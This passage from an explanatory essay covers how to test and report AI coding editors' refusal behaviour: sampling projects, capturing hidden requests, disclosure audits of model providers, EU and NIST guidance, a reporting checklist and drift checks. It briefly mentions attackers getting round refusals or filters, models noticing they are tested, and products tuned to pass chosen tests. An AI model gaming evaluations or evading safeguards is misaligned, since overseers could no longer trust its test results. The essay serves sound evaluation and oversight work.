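The cheapest solution is to spread the prompts over many projects. If each prompt runs with one project, chosen at random, then roughly

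variance of the average effect = V / c + R / n

The standard error for projects in general is √(V / c + R / n), where V is the variance of the effect between projects, c is the number of projects, R is the remaining variance between prompts and n is the number of prompts. Suppose, for illustration, that the effect varies between projects with a standard deviation of 6 points. In the example, R / n is 2.5². With one project, the standard error is √(6² + 2.5²), or 6.5 points, and the interval around the 7-point effect runs from about −6 to 20. Spreading the same 200 prompts over 16 projects lowers the standard error to 2.9 points. If the average effect were still 7 points, the interval would be about 1 to 13.

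A test with one project can't reveal this problem because it can't estimate V. The narrow interval in the example is correct for that project but would be misleading as a statement about the editor.

Results for prompts from the same project may rise and fall together, so the tester should calculate the uncertainty by project, for example by repeatedly drawing whole projects at random from the sample. In Miller's example of a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was about three times as large as the one that treated every question as independent.

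Testers need to choose the projects as carefully as the prompts. A developer could draw them at random from consenting users' projects, and an outsider could use public collections of coding sessions. It makes sense to group the projects by type first, such as websites, security tools and data analysis, and draw from each group. Security tools may be rare, but their context seems most likely to make a suspicious request ordinary. If the sample includes a larger share of them than users have, the tester has to give them less weight in the overall average.

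The test also needs to sample different editor states, because the same project can produce a different request depending on which file is open, what the user viewed earlier and how long the conversation has run. Each real context then needs a placebo of matching length.

Projects chosen because they cause failures belong in a separate test, not in the random sample.

### When the product hides its request or needs a person

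Some products don't let the tester see the final request. Cursor assembles it on its own servers, even for users who supply their own API key, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*. A recording made on the tester's computer therefore misses anything the servers add.

A tester can sometimes capture the request further along, by having Cursor's servers send it to a gateway that the tester controls. The gateway records the request and passes it on to the model. LiteLLM, which makes such a gateway, warns that newer versions of Cursor don't show the necessary setting on every plan, and that Cursor decides which models and modes accept a custom key. Cursor may also behave differently with a custom key than with an ordinary subscription.

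If the request stays hidden, the tester can still run the experiment inside the product. They can give the editor the same prompt with the login project open, with the recipe project open and with an empty folder. The hidden system prompt, filters and settings are presumably the same each time, so differences in the responses show the effect of the project. This doesn't separate the effect of the open file from that of the list of recent files, unless the product lets the tester turn one of them off. It is still much better evidence than a test using a reconstructed prompt with missing parts.

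Other products have no way to send prompts automatically, so a person has to type or paste each one, which keeps the sample small. With 50 prompts instead of 200 and the same pattern of results, the interval for the editor's 7-point effect would run from about −3 to 17, and the tester couldn't be sure of its direction. A larger hand-run test may be worth the effort if the decision is important enough.

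Combining both methods takes less work. The tester runs the full set of prompts through the API with the best available copy of the editor's context, then runs a random sample by hand in the product. If the two methods disagree on the same prompts more often than repeated runs of either one do, the copy has left out something important and the API results shouldn't stand in for the product. If they mostly agree, the API results are more credible, although a sample of 50 prompts can't rule out a difference of several percentage points.

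People also introduce errors that a program would not. They may leave a tab open from the previous trial, rephrase a prompt or stop early when an answer looks safe. It helps to follow a written procedure, randomise the order of conditions and save every answer. The person who runs the prompts should not score the answers.

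## What developers disclose, and what a report should state

Most companies that build on a model can't run such tests themselves, so they rely on published results and need to know whether those results apply to the system they will be using. In 2026, two teams audited providers' public documents to see whether an outsider could find this out.

### From a version name to a safety result

A company that uses a model through an API may want to trace the version name returned with an answer to a published safety test of the same version, and then to the policy on what that version may and may not do. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, call this connection the chain of custody. They looked for it at nine companies that sell access to their own models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and did not find a complete chain at any of them.

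The version name is the easiest part to find. All nine companies offer names that contain a date or version number, but some names are aliases, which the company can point to a new model at any time. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in 19 months, so a tester who recorded only the alias could not tell later which release they had tested. Only two of the nine publish a central list of which version each alias points to.

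Matching a version to its test results is harder. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The card does not specify which dated version produced the results.

Only Anthropic received credit for naming the version it tested, and the credit was partial. Since the Claude 4.6 generation, its model names have referred to fixed versions, and the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released version. However, some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest scores among several internal versions, some of which had no safeguards.

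Customers still have to take Anthropic's word that the API serves the version it names, with the prompt and filters used in the tests. None of the nine companies offers a way to check this. Requiring such a check is a demanding standard for a closed model, and Abraham and Bucknall's scoring guide also includes a looser wording, under which an outsider only has to be able to connect the model in the API to a particular published evaluation. Anthropic's documents for Opus 4.7 arguably allow that, so the score of zero out of nine depends partly on how much proof is required.

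None of the nine ties its content policy to a model version either. This gap seems less serious, since a company can sensibly apply one usage policy to all its models. It would matter if the policy changed between two tests, because graders might pass an answer in one test and fail the same answer in the other.

Chatbot users are told even less. Seven of the companies run a chatbot, and none discloses which dated version of its model the chatbot uses.

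Replicate, which hosts other developers' models, does better by identifying each deployment with a hash, a short code computed from the deployed files that changes if the files do. A tester who records the hash can later request exactly the same deployment, provided that Replicate runs the files the hash was computed from.

The other audit, *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML and covered 13 providers (seven developers and six hosts). None met its full standard, which also required providers to state clearly when a change in behaviour would lead them to test again or narrow their earlier safety claims. *Silent Updates* doesn't cite this audit, and it is unclear whether the two share authors or data. They use the same terms and their samples probably overlap, so it's safest not to treat the second result as independent confirmation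 of the first.

Both audits cover only public documents. A developer may keep a private register that links every test to the exact weights, prompt and filter settings, and an outsider would not know. Abraham and Bucknall make the same point about the low scores they report, which they don't regard as evidence of misconduct. Seven of the nine developers publish numerical safety results, so the gap doesn't mean that developers fail to test.

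One person scored the companies for *Silent Updates*, and a co-author then checked the evidence but did not score them independently. The zeros are probably more reliable than the companies' total scores, because the researchers searched for counterexamples to each zero.

### What is a duty and what is advice

The European Union's AI Act imposes legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose models. The Code of Practice is a voluntary way to meet them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), companies may show compliance by other means, and the European Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026. According to the Commission, the Code's safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models, which the Act classes as having systemic risk.

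According to GovAI's *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, companies that sign this part of the Code must include the system prompt in their Model Reports, along with the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them and which topics it should refuse. This requirement does not by itself make the prompt public.

The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) leaves out most of what a code editor adds. It includes a principle of contextual risk assessment, but it applies to model providers, not to AI systems built on their models. A company that makes an editor with someone else's model would not normally have to document the file lists and reminders its editor adds.

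In the United States, NIST's guidance is voluntary. Its January 2026 draft on benchmark evaluations covers models and agents, and includes a section on reporting results. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) describes the draft as treating an agent's scaffold as one of a test's settings. A later NIST draft, on public documentation, uses "shall", but this binds only organisations that choose to adopt the document and claim to conform to it.

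The most detailed advice is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments that includes the UK and the US. The paper draws on work by NIST and the UK's AI Security Institute. It advises evaluators to keep full logs of inputs and outputs, including those of any AI judge, and to record the model version, provider, exact version of the testing code, prompt templates, settings and scoring method. It also advises them to state whether safeguards were on and justify the choice. If a model remarks that it is being tested, evaluators should report that with the results.

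This advice is mainly for tests of ability. It formally excludes refusal tests, tests of agents and tests of how a model tends to behave, though the document notes that its practices suit many tests of agents. Anyone testing whether an editor's context makes a model less likely to refuse would therefore be using the advice outside its stated scope.

### Results before and after safeguards

Whether safeguards were on can change what a result means. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, a proposal from the research organisation FAR.AI, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) want developers to report results both with and without safeguards, which here include refusal training as well as filters. Developers would first test a version that refuses nothing, to find out how much harm the model could help with, and then the version with safeguards, to find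 out how often it does help.

Their example compares two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o. Both correctly answered 70–75% of a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry. The researchers then rewrote the questions as open requests and kept the 39 that a safety classifier labelled unsafe. GPT-4o complied with 50% of these and o1 with 10–15%.

Readers need both test results, because the first alone would make the two models look equally dangerous and the second alone would not show o1's underlying capability, which matters if an attacker steals its weights or gets around its refusals. If a regulator considered a score above 60% on the chemistry questions too high, GPT-4o would need stronger safeguards before any release. OpenAI might still be able to offer o1 safely through an API, but would have to protect its weights.

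The example is more useful as an illustration than as a measurement of the models. FAR.AI had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated those versions' knowledge from multiple-choice questions that the released models rarely refuse. o1's rate corresponds to only about four to six answers out of 39 requests.

One objection is that a single good argument for safety should be enough, since it may not matter whether a model refuses if it knows nothing dangerous. Bowen and colleagues reply that the refusal results would still show whether the safeguards are likely to work on a more capable successor. That is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker one for delaying the current model's release. A version that refuses nothing is also a security risk in itself, and they recommend tightly restricting access to it.

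The second test may still run over the bare API, so a claim about an editor needs a third result, from the complete product.

### A reporting checklist

Prompts, settings, scoring methods and the choice of API provider can all change a score, as Epoch AI's *Why Benchmarking Is Hard* explains, so a safety report should record at least the following:

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Version name returned with each answer | An alias may point to a new model, and a fallback model may have answered |
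| Date of each run | Prompts, filters and even weights can change while the name stays the same |
| Route, including the host or the product's version | Microsoft's Azure service applies a default content filter to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own API does not |
| Full system prompt | The same model can fail several times as often without a product's instructions |
| Tool definitions | They reach the model as text, and tools with similar abilities can produce different behaviour |
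| Injected context, its position and how the tester chose it | One open file can change an answer, and files chosen to cause failures say little about ordinary use |
| Settings, such as reasoning effort, temperature and length limits | An attack can succeed twice as often when reasoning is off |
| Safeguards and fallback, including how often each one acted | The score may mostly describe the fallback model |
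| Scoring method, including the judge's instructions and the rule for unreadable answers | The same answers can produce very different failure rates |

A report should state the route as well as the version name, because *The Name Is Not the Model* reports that Gemini behaved differently on two routes that returned the same version name.

Saving each request as the model received it is better than saving only the template. If part of the request is hidden, as it is in many products, the report should list that part as "unknown". If the system prompt entry is blank, readers may assume there was no system prompt.

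Suppose a developer announces: "Our model refuses 94% of malware requests, so it is safe to use for coding." The claim doesn't identify the system tested or justify its conclusion. A properly limited version, with invented details, might read:

> On 12 November 2026, we sent version 4.2 of Editor E 200 single-message requests for malware, each with a different, randomly chosen public project open. We used the editor's default prompt, tools and settings, with its filters on. The editor refused 188 requests (94%, with a 95% interval of 90% to 97%). Model X, version 2026-10-01, handled 160 requests and refused 152. The fallback model, Y, handled the other 40 and refused 36. An AI judge scored every response, and agreed with a human grader on 47 of 50 randomly sampled responses. We did not test longer conversations, private projects or users who rephrase a refused request.

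The full prompt, tool definitions, project list and judge's instructions would go in an appendix. This claim is much harder to use in an advertisement, but companies can see from it that the result applies to Editor E and may not apply to Model X in another editor.

### Do published prompts help attackers?

A published system prompt may help an attacker find an exception in the rules or imitate the wording of a trusted instruction. But keeping it secret gives limited protection, because attackers can try requests on the product itself and prompts leak. Anthropic already publishes most of the prompts for its chat models. There is a stronger case for withholding the exact rules of a filter, which attackers could use to plan a way round it, and test questions about weapons, which they could use as a list of what to ask.

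A developer that won't publish a prompt can publish a hash of it, like the one Replicate uses for deployments. Anyone who has the prompt can compute the same hash, but nobody can realistically recover a long prompt from the hash. If two reports list the same hash, both tests used the same prompt. An auditor who sees the prompt later can also check that it is the one the developer tested.

Changing one character of a prompt changes its whole fingerprint, so a prompt that contains today's date has a new fingerprint every day. The developer can avoid this by fingerprinting only the fixed text and listing the parts that vary. Someone can easily guess a short text, such as a file path, and check the guess against the fingerprint, so the developer should add a long random string to the text before computing the fingerprint and keep that string secret. Readers also can't tell from a fingerprint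 whether the prompt contains any safety rules, so the developer should include a short description of the prompt.

### Private code and access for auditors

The objection about private code is stronger, because injected context may contain a customer's source code, names and passwords. A tester can publish redacted logs that keep the tags, the order and approximate length of each part, and replace each private item with a consistent placeholder. The log should mark every replacement. Redaction slightly changes the test for anyone who reruns it, so the original tester should run a sample of requests with and without redaction and report whether the results changed. For many purposes, using public projects from the start is simpler.

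Redaction can remove the detail that caused a failure, in which case someone outside the company needs to see the original. Bowen and colleagues propose that developers give full methods and results in confidence to government bodies such as AI safety institutes, which would write public summaries. The public would still have to trust the institute instead of the developer, but this is an improvement if the institute can inspect the logs and repeat some of the tests.

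Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine companies have terms of service that could restrict benchmarking by independent researchers. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit it, although Cohere received one of the highest scores for disclosure. The other five, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have broader clauses about competing products that might also cover benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

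### When a report goes out of date

Products change so often that a detailed report may be out of date by the time anyone reads it. A report that gives the test date is still a correct record of what the tester found, and without it nobody could tell what has changed, but it soon stops supporting claims about the current product. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, another ICML paper, argues that tests of a model's visible answers can't reliably show whether it will stay aligned after an update, so developers have to test again.

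*RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models, recommends testing each update on a fixed set of requests and on a fresh set. The fixed set allows a direct comparison between versions, and the fresh one can reveal problems that the old requests miss. For the fixed set, *RADE* defines behavioural drift as

D = Pr[g_t(x) ≠ g_{t+1}(x)]

Here x is a request, g_t(x) is the type of outcome from version t, such as an answer or a refusal, and D is the probability that the next version produces a different type. Suppose a tester gives an editor the same 500 requests before and after an update. The new version answers 20 requests that the old one refused, and refuses 20 that the old one answered. The refusal rate stays the same, but D is 40/500, or 8%, and the tester can read the 40 requests whose outcomes changed.

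If two runs of the old version differ on 7% of requests, a drift of 8% is little evidence that the new version behaves differently. D also does not measure changes within a type, such as when an answer is replaced by a more harmful answer, so *RADE* recommends scoring the content as well.

Running a full safety test every day would cost too much, but cheaper checks can indicate when to run one. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) detect changes in a model from the probabilities it assigns to a single output token. This works only on APIs that provide those probabilities, and it can't show whether a change affects safety. *ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies* proposes that researchers who rely on hosted LLM APIs publish a small set of test requests, a machine-readable record of the system they used and a script for repeating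 the check. Readers could then check whether the system's behaviour has changed.

If a developer doesn't announce changes, outsiders can only guess when to repeat a test. Abraham and Bucknall suggest three kinds of change that would require the developer to act. A large change in abilities or refusals would require a full new evaluation, and a smaller measurable drift in behaviour would require updated documentation. A change to a component, such as the system prompt, a filter, the tools or the routing, would require a log entry within a fixed period, even if the developer expected it to make no difference. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations, and they acknowledge that a developer could tune its product to pass the chosen tests while its behaviour changed elsewhere. The rule about components is harder to evade this way because it doesn't depend on a test score.
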